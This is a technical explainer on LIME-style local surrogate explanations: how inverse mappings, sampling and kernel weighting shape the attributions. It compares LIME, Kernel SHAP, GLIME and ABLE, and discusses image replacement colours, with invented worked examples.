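# Sampling and feature inversion in local surrogate explanations of model predictions

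## How does a local surrogate explanation work, and where does the inverse mapping come in?

A local surrogate explanation accounts for one prediction of a machine-learning model, called the black-box model (f). The input whose prediction needs explaining is the instance (x). The method fits a much simpler model, the surrogate (g), to f's outputs on inputs close to x. It only requires sending inputs to f and observing the outputs, so it suits models that nobody can usefully inspect. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, counts two kinds of these: functions too complicated for any human to comprehend, and functions that their owners keep proprietary.

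The best-known local surrogate method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy*, trace the use of simple stand-ins for complicated models back to earlier work, including a 1996 method that extracted decision trees from trained networks. They credit LIME with adding the interpretable representation, a short description of the instance in units a person understands, such as words, image regions or value ranges. The explanation is given in these units, even though the black-box model may compute with pixel values or with long lists of numbers that stand for words.

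The surrogate takes descriptions and the black-box model takes full inputs, so someone has to choose a rule for turning a changed description back into an input. This rule is the inverse mapping (h), also called feature inversion.

### The procedure on a five-word review

In this invented example, a classifier returns the probability that a film review is positive. It starts at 0.5, adds 0.4 if the review contains "brilliant", and subtracts 0.2 if it contains "slow", but the explainer can't see this rule. For the review "slow start but brilliant ending", the classifier returns 0.7.

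The explainer first splits the review into its five words. A mask (z) is a list of five ones and zeros, where a one keeps a word and a zero removes it. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe how LIME's default implementation draws masks. It chooses how many words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then chooses that many words at random. If a word occurred twice in the review, a single zero would remove both occurrences. Five words allow only 32 masks, so one could try them all here, but fifty distinct words would allow about a quadrillion. The implementation draws 5,000 by default.

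Next, the inverse mapping rebuilds a text from each mask. The simplest rule deletes the words marked zero and closes the gaps. The explainer sends each rebuilt text to the classifier and records the output.

| Mask | Rebuilt text | Output of f | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1,1,1) | slow start but brilliant ending | 0.7 | 1.00 |
| (0,1,1,1,1) | start but brilliant ending | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| (1,1,1,0,1) | slow start but ending | 0.3 | 0.91 |
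| (0,0,1,1,1) | but brilliant ending | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| (1,0,0,1,0) | slow brilliant | 0.7 | 0.34 |
| (0,0,1,0,0) | but | 0.5 | 0.09 |

The weights in the last column give texts closer to the original more influence. Mardaoui and Garreau write the weight as $\exp(-d^2/2\nu^2)$, where $d$ is the cosine distance between the mask and the all-ones mask, and $\nu$ is a bandwidth, 0.25 by default, that sets how fast the weight falls as distance grows. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. For a mask that keeps $k$ of five words, $d = 1-\sqrt{k/5}$, which gives the numbers in the table. The distance depends only on how many words are kept, so dropping "but" takes a text as far from the original as dropping "brilliant" does. The rebuilt texts and their weights together make up the neighbourhood.

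Finally, the explainer fits a linear function of the mask to the recorded outputs by weighted regression. The default is ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, though Mardaoui and Garreau treat the penalty as negligible with 5,000 samples and a few dozen words. Because the invented rule is a sum of separate word effects, the fit recovers it, with an intercept of 0.5 and coefficients of −0.2 for "slow", 0.4 for "brilliant" and zero for the other words. The explainer shows the user these coefficients as the attributions.

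### The objective

LIME's choice of surrogate fits on one line, here with the inverse mapping written in:

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(h(z))-g(z)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

The explanation $\xi(x)$ is the surrogate that minimizes the right-hand side. $G$ is the family of candidate surrogates, which in the example contains all linear functions of five binary inputs. The sum runs over the sampled masks $z$, and $\pi_x(z)$ is the closeness weight. $f(h(z))$ is the black-box model's output on the rebuilt input, and $g(z)$ is the surrogate's output on the mask. $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any surrogate with more than K non-zero coefficients, which puts a hard cap on the length of the explanation. Finding the exact optimum under such a cap is intractable, so they pick K units with the Lasso, a regression that drives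 weak coefficients to zero, and then refit those units' coefficients by least squares.

Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) write each sample as both a mask and an input, but they don't use the symbol $h$ for the map from mask to input and say only that they "recover the sample in the original representation". Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named the map $h_x$ and restated the aim of local methods as making $g(z)$ close to $f(h_x(z))$. (One theorem in the same paper writes $h_x^{-1}$ for what is evidently the same map.) *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, puts an explicit masking operator into LIME's objective. The subscript $x$ matters because a mask of five ones contains no words, so $h_x$ can turn it into a review only by holding a copy of that review.

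The black-box model enters the objective only through $f(h(z))$, so two explainers with the same masks and weights will fit different numbers if they rebuild the text differently. For instance, the version of text LIME in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) removes a word by replacing it with a placeholder for an unknown word. The mask (0,1,1,1,1) then yields a placeholder followed by "start but brilliant ending", which a classifier may score differently from the text with the word deleted. The coefficients therefore depend on the replacement, which is whatever $h$ puts in place of a removed unit.

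### Kernel SHAP runs the same loop

Lundberg and Lee's own method, SHAP, is based on Shapley values from game theory. A participant's Shapley value is their share of what a group earns together. It is the average change in the group's earnings when that participant joins, over every order in which the group could have assembled. Here the participants are the five words and the earnings are $f(h(z))$.

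Computing this directly means comparing outputs with and without each word across many subsets. Lundberg and Lee showed that a weighted linear regression gives the same values, and Kernel SHAP is that regression. It draws masks, rebuilds inputs, queries the black-box model and fits a linear surrogate, as LIME does. It drops the complexity penalty and replaces the closeness weight with

$$\pi(z)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}$$

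where $M$ is the number of units and $|z|$ the number that the mask keeps. The weight is infinite for the full and the empty mask. The surrogate must therefore match the black-box model exactly at both ends, and the attributions must add up to the difference between those two outputs.

Kernel SHAP and LIME weight partly masked texts differently. For a five-word review, Kernel SHAP gives 30, 20, 20 and 30 per cent of its finite weight to the texts with one, two, three and four words removed, whereas LIME's default sampling and bandwidth give them about 46, 33, 17 and 4 per cent. Kernel SHAP therefore gives as much total weight to texts with only one word left as to texts with only one word removed.

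Any sensible weighting recovers the additive rule above, but the choice matters if the classifier instead starts at 0.5 and adds 0.4 only when "brilliant" and "ending" are both present. With the same inverse mapping and classifier outputs, Kernel SHAP gives 0.2 to each of these two words and exactly zero to the other three. LIME's default weighting, with many samples and no cap on the number of words, gives about 0.26 to each of the two and about −0.02 to each of the other three. LIME's surrogate also returns about 0.83 for the full review, where the classifier returns 0.90.

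Lundberg and Lee criticize LIME for mismatches of this sort and call its weighting heuristic. They prove that Shapley values are the only attributions of this linear form with three properties: exact agreement with $f$ at the instance, zero attribution for units absent from the instance, and no drop in a unit's attribution when the model changes so that the unit contributes more. The theorem holds for a given $h$, so it determines how to weight the masks but not how to turn them into inputs.

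### Three choices and the map between two of them

Sokol and colleagues divide LIME into three modules that a user can swap separately: the interpretable representation, the sampling and the generation of the explanation. The representation could use single words or pairs of neighbouring words, the sampling determines which variations to try, and a decision tree could replace the linear surrogate in generating the explanation. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's variants, sorts them nearly the same way, into changes to feature generation, sample generation and feature attribution.

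The representation defines what a zero means, and the sampler sets features to zero. The black-box model can't accept the resulting samples directly, so the inverse mapping $h$ converts them into inputs for the model. The same $h$ works with a different surrogate, but changing the features from words to word pairs requires a new one.

Texts and images require this step because, as Sokol and colleagues observe, sampling raw characters or pixels would be meaningless. For tables, an explainer can draw new rows near the instance directly, query the black-box model on them, and work out their descriptions afterwards. That order requires only the forward map, the rule that turns an input into its description. However, the sampler must then keep the rows close to the instance, which masks would otherwise do by varying only that instance's units.

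The forward map is usually easy to state. For example, it lists which of the five words occur in a text or records which age band a person falls into. Reversing it is easy only if each description belongs to a single input. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, find that this holds for texts and images if the explainer stays within one instance and the replacement and the text's preprocessing are fixed in advance. The explainer must also store what the mask omits, which is the word order for a text, or the original pixels and the layout of the regions for an image. So the inverse is unique partly by convention. The review "brilliant ending but slow start" has the same bag-of-words description as the original, but the inverse never produces it because it always uses the one word order it stored.

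Tabular data has no such convention. Suppose the instance is a person aged 34, and the representation divides ages into under 30, 30 to 50, and over 50. The forward map loses information twice, first by turning 34 into a band and then by reducing every band to "same as the instance" or "different". A zero for age means "different", so it could stand for 19 or 80. To turn a zero back into an age, LIME picks another band at random and draws a value inside it from a normal distribution, so the same mask can produce different people on different draws. Sokol and Flach correctly described the forward map for tables as many-to-one. A year earlier, *bLIMEy* had described it as one-to-one with an ill-defined inverse, but a one-to-one correspondence would have an inverse. A many-to-one map also limits how closely the surrogate can match the model, because if one mask leads to two different outputs,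 no function of the mask can match both. *LIMEtree* (2020), a variant of LIME that uses decision trees as surrogates, therefore requires a one-to-one map for perfect fidelity.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate reproduces the black-box model's outputs in the neighbourhood. The squared-error term in LIME's objective measures it. Faithfulness is how correctly the explanation describes what the black-box model's output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make a similar distinction between mimicking a model's decisions and representing the reasoning behind them, and treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

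Many authors do not distinguish fidelity from faithfulness. Ribeiro and colleagues use "local fidelity" and "locally faithful" interchangeably, and they suggest showing users an estimate of faithfulness that measures the fit on the sampled masks, which is fidelity. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) reports that the literature uses both words for how well an explanation captures a model's behaviour. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of evaluation metrics, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) define fidelity as reflecting the model's true reasoning, which this report calls faithfulness. *ABLE* (2025), which proposes another local surrogate method, distinguishes the two but holds that accurate local imitation ensures a faithful explanation.

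A surrogate can match a model's predictions without using the same features. In the data on reoffending that Rudin discusses, age and criminal history correlate with race, so a surrogate that uses race can reproduce the predictions of a model that uses only age and criminal history. A surrogate can also identify the right features while getting a prediction wrong. For the "brilliant ending" rule, Kernel SHAP's surrogate predicts 0.7 for the one-word text "brilliant", where the classifier returns 0.5, but it gives credit to exactly the two words on which the classifier's output depends.

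Jacovi and Goldberg identify the assumption that would justify inferring faithfulness from fidelity, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Rudin's case is a counterexample. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) apply the same distinction to surrogates in a different sense, open language models that stand in for closed ones. They compute one score for agreement on outputs and another for agreement on how the outputs change when parts of the prompt are removed, and they regard a high first score with a low second as a critical failure.

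The inverse mapping $h$ also limits what fidelity measures, because the surrogate is scored only on inputs that $h$ builds. In the five-word example, those are the 32 texts that deletion can produce, all in the original word order. The reordered text "brilliant ending but slow start" is not among them, so the surrogate's fidelity would still be perfect if the classifier returned 0.1 for it.

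## What does the surrogate measure once the inverse mapping is fixed?

The five-word example had only 32 masks, and its inverse mapping always built the same text from the same mask. An image with 100 regions has about $10^{30}$ masks, so the explainer has to use a sample of them. The inverse mapping $h$ may also be random, as when LIME fills in an age from another age band. We can still write down exactly what the surrogate approaches as the sample grows.

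### The surrogate fits an average output

Let $p(z)$ be the probability that the sampler draws mask $z$, and $\pi(z)$ the weight that the mask receives. With many samples, the average weighted squared error approaches

$$L(g)=\sum_z p(z)\,\pi(z)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(h(z))-g(z))^2\bigr]$$

where the expectation averages over any randomness in $h$. Now define $F(z)=\mathbb{E}[f(h(z))]$, the black-box model's average output over everything that $h$ might build from $z$. The error on one rebuilt input splits into two parts, $f(h(z))-F(z)$ and $F(z)-g(z)$. For a given mask, the first part averages to zero and the second is a constant, so their product drops out when one squares the sum and takes the average:

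$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(h(z))-g(z))^2\bigr]=\mathrm{Var}\bigl(f(h(z))\bigr)+\bigl(F(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

The variance doesn't depend on $g$, so no choice of surrogate can reduce it. The surrogate that best fits the recorded outputs is therefore the one that best fits $F$. If $h$ is deterministic, $F(z)$ is $f(h(z))$.

The derivation requires the weight to depend only on the mask, as LIME's default weights do. If an explainer weighted each rebuilt input by its own distance from the instance, $F$ would become a weighted average that favours the nearer replacements. The complexity penalty must also be negligible, because a strong penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero.

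So $f$ matters only on the inputs that $h$ produces, and a model may behave quite differently elsewhere without changing the surrogate.

### One model, three explanations

Let $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ and let the instance be $(4,2)$, so the output is 8. The mask has two entries, and all four masks get equal weight. Under these conditions the least-squares coefficient for $x_1$ is the average effect of keeping $x_1$, taken once with $x_2$ kept and once with $x_2$ removed:

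$$w_1=\tfrac12\Bigl[\bigl(F(1,1)-F(0,1)\bigr)+\bigl(F(1,0)-F(0,0)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The formula for $w_2$ is the same with the two features swapped. Suppose the inverse mapping replaces removed values with $(r_1,r_2)$. The mask $(0,1)$ then maps to the input $(r_1,2)$, the mask $(1,0)$ to $(4,r_2)$, and the empty mask to $(r_1,r_2)$. With zeros as replacements, the four outputs are 8, 0, 0 and 0, so $w_1=\tfrac12[(8-0)+(0-0)]=4$, and by symmetry $w_2=4$. The table adds two other replacements. Its last column gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outputs that the surrogate reproduces.

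| Replacement | $F(1,1)$ | $F(0,1)$ | $F(1,0)$ | $F(0,0)$ | Coefficients | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (4, 4) | 0.67 |
| (3, 2) | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | (2, 0) | 1.00 |
| (6, 2) | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 | (−4, 0) | 1.00 |

The general result is $w_1=(4-r_1)(2+r_2)/2$ and $w_2=(2-r_2)(4+r_1)/2$. The factor $4-r_1$ accounts for the change of sign. The output rises with $x_1$ in all three rows, but the instance's value of 4 is lower than the replacement of 6, so keeping the feature lowers the output. The coefficient measures the effect of having the instance's value *instead of the replacement*, so it is a mistake to read −4 as "this model penalizes $x_1$".

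The coefficients for $x_2$ are zero because the replacement equals the instance's own value. Removing $x_2$ then changes nothing, even though doubling it would double the output. Fidelity doesn't reveal this problem. The two explanations that give $x_2$ a zero coefficient fit perfectly, while the one that gives both features nonzero coefficients fits worst, because no sum of separate effects can reproduce a product on four distinct corners. Kernel SHAP doesn't help, because with two units its coefficients are the same as these. Shapley values also average a feature's effect over the two orders in which the features can be added.

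If $h$ instead picks 3 or 6 at random for $x_1$ and always puts 2 for $x_2$, then $F$ is 8 when the mask keeps $x_1$ and 9 when it doesn't. The coefficient is −1, halfway between 2 and −4. The surrogate matches $F$ exactly, but its $R^2$ on the recorded outputs is only about 0.05, because the same mask can give either 6 or 12. A low score can therefore come from randomness in $h$ rather than a badly chosen surrogate.

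### Sampling and weighting share the work of locality

A local explanation should describe $f$ near the instance. In $L(g)$, the sampler's probability $p(z)$ and the kernel weight $\pi(z)$ appear only as a product. Drawing masks evenly and giving distant ones little weight therefore leads to the same limit as drawing close masks more often and weighting every draw equally. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) prove this equivalence in *GLIME*, a generalization of LIME, and use it to move the whole kernel into the sampler.

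With a limited sample the two routes come apart, because a weight can act only on masks that the sampler has drawn. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe the default for images: LIME keeps each region with probability one half, independently of the others, and builds 1,000 images. With 100 regions, it removes about 50 from a typical image, and about 95 per cent of images lose between 40 and 60. The probability of removing ten or fewer is

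$$\frac{1}{2^{100}}\sum_{k=0}^{10}\binom{100}{k}\approx 1.5\times10^{-17}$$

At 1,000 images per explanation, one would expect to wait some 65 trillion explanations for the first such image.

The default kernel hardly tries to correct for this. Garreau and Mardaoui report the same cosine kernel for images as for text, with the bandwidth again at 0.25. (The documentation of the LIME package lists a width of 25 for text because, as Mardaoui and Garreau explain, the code multiplies the distance by 100.) When a mask removes a share $t$ of the regions, its weight is

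$$\psi(t)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\cdot 0.25^2}\right)$$

The weight is 0.98 with a tenth of the regions removed and 0.50 with half removed. Across the usual range of 40 to 60 removed regions, it only falls from 0.67 to 0.34. In the large-sample limit, weighting lowers the average number of removed regions only from 50 to about 49. The default target is therefore an image with about half its regions removed, and more samples only make the estimate of that target more precise.

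Narrowing the kernel without changing the sampler doesn't produce images closer to the original. The most intact of 1,000 sampled images will typically still lack about 35 of the 100 regions, and with a bandwidth of 0.05 it gets a weight of about 0.0005. LIME also includes the unaltered image in the sample, with a weight of 1. That image would then have most of the total weight in the regression, and one image can't determine 100 coefficients.

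Text fares better because its sampler first draws the number of words to delete. In a text with 100 distinct words, one sample in ten loses ten words or fewer.

For tables, the package cuts each numerical column into quartiles by default and sets a mask entry to one when the sampled row falls in the same quartile as the instance. This happens about a quarter of the time, so a sampled row with ten numerical columns matches the instance on two or three of them on average. The chance of matching on at least nine is about 3 in 100,000, so even the default 5,000 samples are unlikely to include such a row. The kernel here uses Euclidean distance, with a default width of 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. With the same exponential form, a row that matches on a quarter of the columns gets a weight of about 0.51, and a row that matches on none still gets 0.41.

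Tan and colleagues trace LIME's instability to the opposite problem, weights so small that the ridge penalty dominates the fit and pushes every coefficient towards zero. Using a formula that divides the squared Euclidean distance by $0.25^2$, they calculate a weight of about $10^{-70}$ for an image with 10 of 20 regions removed and $10^{-7}$ for an image with one region removed. The default cosine kernel would give these images weights of 0.50 and 0.995. Their diagnosis therefore applies to a far narrower kernel than the default that Garreau and Mardaoui describe.

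This changes how to read their experiments on 100 ImageNet photographs. They compared the 20 top-ranked regions across ten random seeds, dividing the number of regions two lists share by the number that appear in either. At a width of 0.25, LIME scored about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, so two runs agreed on about 11 regions out of 20. GLIME-Binomial, the version that samples from the reweighted distribution, looked stable with 200 to 400 samples. But their formula for it removes each region with a probability of about one in nine million at that width. Taken literally, the formula implies that 2,048 samples of a 40-region image would include no altered image in more than 99 runs out of 100, and agreement between such runs would be meaningless. Their width of 5, where most samples have a weight of about 0.45, is the setting closest to LIME's default. At that width, the differences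 between LIME and GLIME-Binomial shrank quickly towards zero as the sample grew, as the equivalence predicts.

They also prove how many samples are enough for the estimated coefficients to come within $\epsilon$ of the limit. For LIME the bound grows with $d^9\,2^{8d}e^{8/\sigma^2}$, where $d$ is the number of regions and $\sigma$ the width, and for GLIME-Binomial with $d^5e^{4/\sigma^2}$. These upper bounds don't establish their conclusion that LIME needs exponentially more samples, because LIME might converge with far fewer samples than its bound requires. The binomial calculation above is enough to show the practical lesson, which is that a narrow neighbourhood calls for a sampler that draws samples from it.

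### What the coefficients converge to

Since the surrogate fits $F$, one can solve the regression on paper. For images, Garreau and Mardaoui derive the value that the coefficient of region $j$ tends to. Written with covariances, their result is

$$\beta_j=\frac{1}{a-b}\Bigl[q_j-\frac{b}{a+(d-1)b}\sum_{k=1}^{d}q_k\Bigr]$$

where $d$ is the number of regions and $q_k$ is the covariance between the output $f(h(z))$ and the mask's entry for region $k$. The variance of a single entry is $a$, and the covariance between two entries is $b$. All of these count each random mask in proportion to its kernel weight, so $a$ and $b$ depend only on the number of regions and the bandwidth.

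The sum corrects for the correlation that the kernel creates between regions. Each further removal cuts the default weight by a larger fraction than the one before. Under this weighting, a mask that keeps region $j$ is therefore slightly less likely to keep any other region than a mask that removes $j$, which makes $b$ slightly negative.

The result assumes that $f$ is bounded, that the explainer doesn't select a subset of regions beforehand, and that the ridge penalty is negligible, which is reasonable with 1,000 images and about 100 regions. The proof that the coefficients converge requires a number of samples that grows with $d^7e^{4/\nu^2}$. At the default bandwidth $\nu=0.25$, the exponential alone is about $6\times10^{27}$, so the proof is no help in choosing how many samples to draw. But in the paper's experiments, 1,000 images were enough for LIME's output to match the formula on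 simple models.

If the bandwidth is very large, every mask has the same weight and the formula shrinks to

$$\beta_j=2\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb{E}[f]\bigr)$$

which is the same as the average output with region $j$ kept minus the average output with it removed. The product example is a case of this. With zeros as replacements, the average output is 4 when the mask keeps $x_1$ and 2 overall, which gives $2(4-2)=4$ again.

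Garreau and Mardaoui work out two kinds of model in more detail. The first is a detector that returns 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. When the shape spans $p$ regions and removing any of them darkens it below the threshold, each region gets a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$. A shape inside one region therefore gets a coefficient of about 1, while the same shape split across four regions gets about 0.125 for each, or half as much in total. The model is the same in both cases, so the software that divides the image affects how important the shape looks.

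The second case is a linear model. Here $F$ is a sum of separate region effects, so the surrogate fits it exactly under any weighting. With black as the replacement, a region's coefficient is the sum over its pixels of the model's coefficient times the pixel's value. With any other replacement, the sum instead uses the difference between each pixel's value and its replacement, and these differences can cancel to zero. In experiments with smooth models, Garreau and Mardaoui find that LIME's coefficients resemble the region totals of integrated gradients. That method adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel along a straight path from a baseline image to the instance.

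Mardaoui and Garreau derive a formula of the same form for text under the same assumptions, but $a$ and $b$ take different values because the text sampler draws its masks differently. They study classifiers that represent a text as a vector of TF-IDF scores, which are high for words that are frequent in the text and rare in the corpus. The software rescales this vector to length one, so deleting one word changes the scores of all the others. For a linear classifier, the surrogate's coefficient for a word is still close to the classifier's own coefficient times the word's TF-IDF score. For small decision trees, the words that determine the prediction get large coefficients.

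The formulas for text and images are both linear in $f$, so the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. One can therefore study a random forest tree by tree. No such rule holds for $h$, as the three rows of the product table show.

The formula for tables is the simplest of the three. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that it has no correction for the other columns. This is because the squared Euclidean distance between a mask and the all-ones mask is the number of zeros in the mask, so the weight is a product of one factor per column. LIME draws the columns independently, and weighting by such a product keeps them independent. The coefficient of column $j$ is then the weighted average output when that column falls in the instance's bin minus the weighted average output when it doesn't.

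Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analyse this default version in the large-sample limit. They prove that for a linear black-box model, the surrogate's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and columns the model ignores get zero. The factor of proportionality is the column's average value inside the instance's bin minus its average value outside, so even a steep effect of age disappears if the two averages are equal. For models that cut the input space into boxes and predict a constant in each, such as regression trees, they find artefacts that can mislead the user. Their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), treats a simpler setting with a linear model, where the coefficients are proportional to the model's partial derivatives at the instance. Even there, changing one parameter of the method can make an important feature vanish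 from the explanation, and the surrogate's local error generally stays above zero.

The kernel's width is a parameter of this sort in all three versions. Mardaoui and Garreau plot the coefficient of the word "came" in one text against this width. With the text, model and deletions held fixed, the coefficient is negative near 0.1 and positive above 0.2. Neither sign is an error, because a narrow kernel averages over nearly complete texts and a wide one over fragments, and a word can raise the prediction in one case and lower it in the other.

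### Moving the neighbourhood

Tabular data allow a more direct test of the effect of distance, because an explainer can perturb raw numbers without going through masks. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) drew 2,000 points evenly from a ball around an instance and fitted a logistic regression to the classes that a neural network assigned them. They used the "half-moons" data, two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. As the ball shrank, the first feature's coefficient went from positive to negative, and the surrogate's agreement with the network improved and then levelled off. To rule out chance, they refitted the surrogate on 500 fresh samples for each radius, and one coefficient still changed sign as the radius changed. They suggest showing the user a range of radii instead of a single one. Fit alone isn't enough to choose a radius, because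 a tiny ball gives an accurate surrogate that covers almost nothing.

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, had already argued that the instance may be the wrong point to centre the sampling on. They used LIME to explain a random forest trained on the half-moons dataset. The forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each of three instances, but LIME produced nearly parallel boundaries for all three. This happened because features that matter across the whole dataset outweighed features that matter locally.

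Their alternative, Local Surrogate, searches outwards from the instance in growing spheres until it finds a point that the classifier puts in another class. It then draws training points evenly from a ball around that point, so that they include both classes. To score a surrogate, they compared its predictions with the classifier's inside a ball around the original instance whose radius was 5 per cent of the distance to the farthest data point. The score is the AUC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of the two classes and 0.5 for a random one.

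| Dataset | LIME | LIME with tuned kernel width | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The middle column is the most relevant to how much the kernel and the sampler each contribute. Laugel and colleagues picked the best kernel width for each dataset, which gained at most 0.03 over the default. Changing where the points were sampled from gained between 0.10 and 0.18.

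Sokol and colleagues object that this experiment ran LIME with its quartile bins switched off. They argue that this removes a source of locality that LIME relies on, makes the two methods incomparable and prevents the result from generalizing. Without bins, LIME draws rows from normal distributions fitted to the whole training table, and only the kernel ties those rows to the instance. But switching the bins back on doesn't bring the rows closer, since a typical row still shares only a quarter of the instance's quartiles. With bins, the surrogate instead compares being inside the instance's quartile with being outside it. Sokol and colleagues are therefore right that the result is limited in scope. It is fair evidence about kernels on raw numbers but little evidence about LIME's default explanations of tables.

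Sokol and colleagues add the requirement that a sample of raw rows must include more than one predicted class, or at least clearly different probabilities. In their trial on an iris flower dataset, some samplers had difficulty reaching the nearest boundary when the instance was far from it.

To stay centred on the instance, an explainer can draw samples directly from the distribution that the kernel implies. In $d$ dimensions, the volume of a thin shell at distance $r$ grows as $r^{d-1}$. The explainer therefore matches a kernel $K(r)$ by picking a direction at random and a distance with density proportional to $K(r)\,r^{d-1}$, and the samples then need no weights. When there are many columns, though, even samples drawn from a local neighbourhood can lie mostly near its edge. Half of the points spread evenly through a 30-dimensional ball lie in the outer 2.3 per cent of its radius.

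GLIME has a variant of this kind for images, GLIME-Gauss, which adds small Gaussian noise to the instance instead of replacing features. Tan and colleagues motivate it by noting that LIME samples only the corners of the box between the instance and the replacement, and that on ImageNet those corners lie at a distance of about 0.7 times the length of the image's pixel vector. GLIME-Gauss also measures a different quantity from LIME. On $f=x_1x_2$ at $(4,2)$, regression on the noise gives the partial derivatives, $(2,4)$, as coefficients for any noise level. These describe the effect of changing a feature slightly, whereas $(4,4)$ describes the effect of replacing it with zero.

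Tan and colleagues also asked people to rate the explanations from 1 to 5 in two tests, each with ten participants. For correct predictions, participants rated how well an explanation matched their own intuition, and GLIME averaged 3.37 against 2.96 for LIME. For wrong predictions, they rated how much an explanation helped them understand the mistake, and GLIME averaged 3.42 against 2.33 for LIME. The second result is more interesting because an explanation can match intuition without matching the model, but it is based on ten images.

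Like Local Surrogate, *ABLE* (2025) samples near the decision boundary, but more tightly. It scatters 150 points around the instance. From each point, it runs an adversarial attack that searches for the smallest change that flips the predicted class, then a second attack that flips the class back. The two resulting points lie close to the boundary, on opposite sides. The surrogate is a logistic regression fitted to all these pairs. The tests covered six tabular datasets with three neural networks each. The best version of ABLE reached an average $R^2$ of 0.906, against 0.502 for LIME, and a version of ABLE had the highest fidelity in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset and network.

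Two details qualify that gap. First, the evaluation points for each method came from its own neighbourhood, so the surrogates had to fit different parts of the model, and a straight line fits a small region more easily than a large one. ABLE used a radius of 0.2 on standardized features, much less than the spread of LIME's samples, although its fidelity fell only from 0.908 to 0.890 when the radius rose to 1.0. Second, three of ABLE's four attacks use the network's gradients, which aren't available to someone who can only query the network. The query-only version averaged 0.831. GLIME, run on the same 18 combinations, averaged 0.502, the same as LIME.

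ABLE's coefficients describe the orientation of the decision boundary near the instance. For a loan applicant close to the threshold, this is much the same as describing what drives the score. For an applicant whom the model rejects with near certainty, the pairs lie far away, and the coefficients describe what would matter to the model if the applicant were already a borderline case.

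## What should replace a removed part of an image?

An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Every combination of the three is a colour, with three zeros meaning black, so no value can mark a pixel as missing. The grid can't have holes either. A convolutional network, a common design for image classifiers, slides small filters over neighbouring pixels and can't compute a filter's output if some of those pixels have no numbers. Text classifiers accept shorter texts, so an explainer can delete a word. Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, attribute this difference to the models rather than to the interpretable representations.

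The inverse mapping $h$ therefore has to fill a removed region with something, and the attribution compares the original region with that replacement. The result depends on the replacement, just as it did when a coefficient of 4 became −4 for the product $x_1x_2$.

### The region's own average colour

By default, LIME fills each removed region with the average colour of its pixels. Sokol and Flach show how little this can remove, using a photograph of a husky that a classifier labels "Eskimo dog". They divided it into 11 regions and painted over all but one.

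| Replacement in ten of the 11 regions | Probability of "Eskimo dog" |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 84% |
| Each region's mean colour | 78% |
| A different random colour for each region | 56% |
| Black | 15% |

In their 2020 preprint, Sokol and Flach reported a prediction of 83 per cent for the original image, 77 per cent with ten regions replaced by mean colour and 9 per cent with the same regions replaced by black. The published figure for black is higher, but black still lowers the prediction by 69 percentage points, compared with 6 for mean colour.

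Painting each region with its mean colour removes so little because the painted regions form a mosaic, a coarse copy of the photograph. Smaller regions make a closer copy, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Sokol and Flach tested this on photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, with the convolutional network Inception v3. They cut each photograph into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 regions and painted over more and more of them, with 100 random choices of regions at each step. They compared 11 colouring rules by the squared difference between the top class's original probability and its probability after painting. Mean colour changed the probability least, and its gap to the other rules widened as the regions got smaller. The other ten rules had nearly the same effect as one another.

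Sokol and Flach conclude that explainers should avoid mean colour. The experiment shows that the model can still recognize the mosaic, but it doesn't establish that the other colours only remove information, because the squared difference also grows when the replacement colour itself distorts the model's prediction.

A region of uniform colour is the extreme case. Suppose every pixel in a patch of sky has the same blue. The mean is that blue, so $h$ builds the same image whether the mask keeps the patch or removes it. The patch then gets zero attribution, like $x_2$ in the product example when its replacement equalled its own value. (LIME's default kernel can leave a small remainder, like the −0.02 for the neutral words in the "brilliant ending" example.)

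The sky can get that zero even when the model relies heavily on it. Suppose a model returns the average blueness of the whole image. Painting a region in its own mean colour never changes that average, so every region gets an attribution of zero, although the output depends only on colour. With this replacement, an attribution shows whether the prediction depends on the detail inside a region, given the region's average colour.

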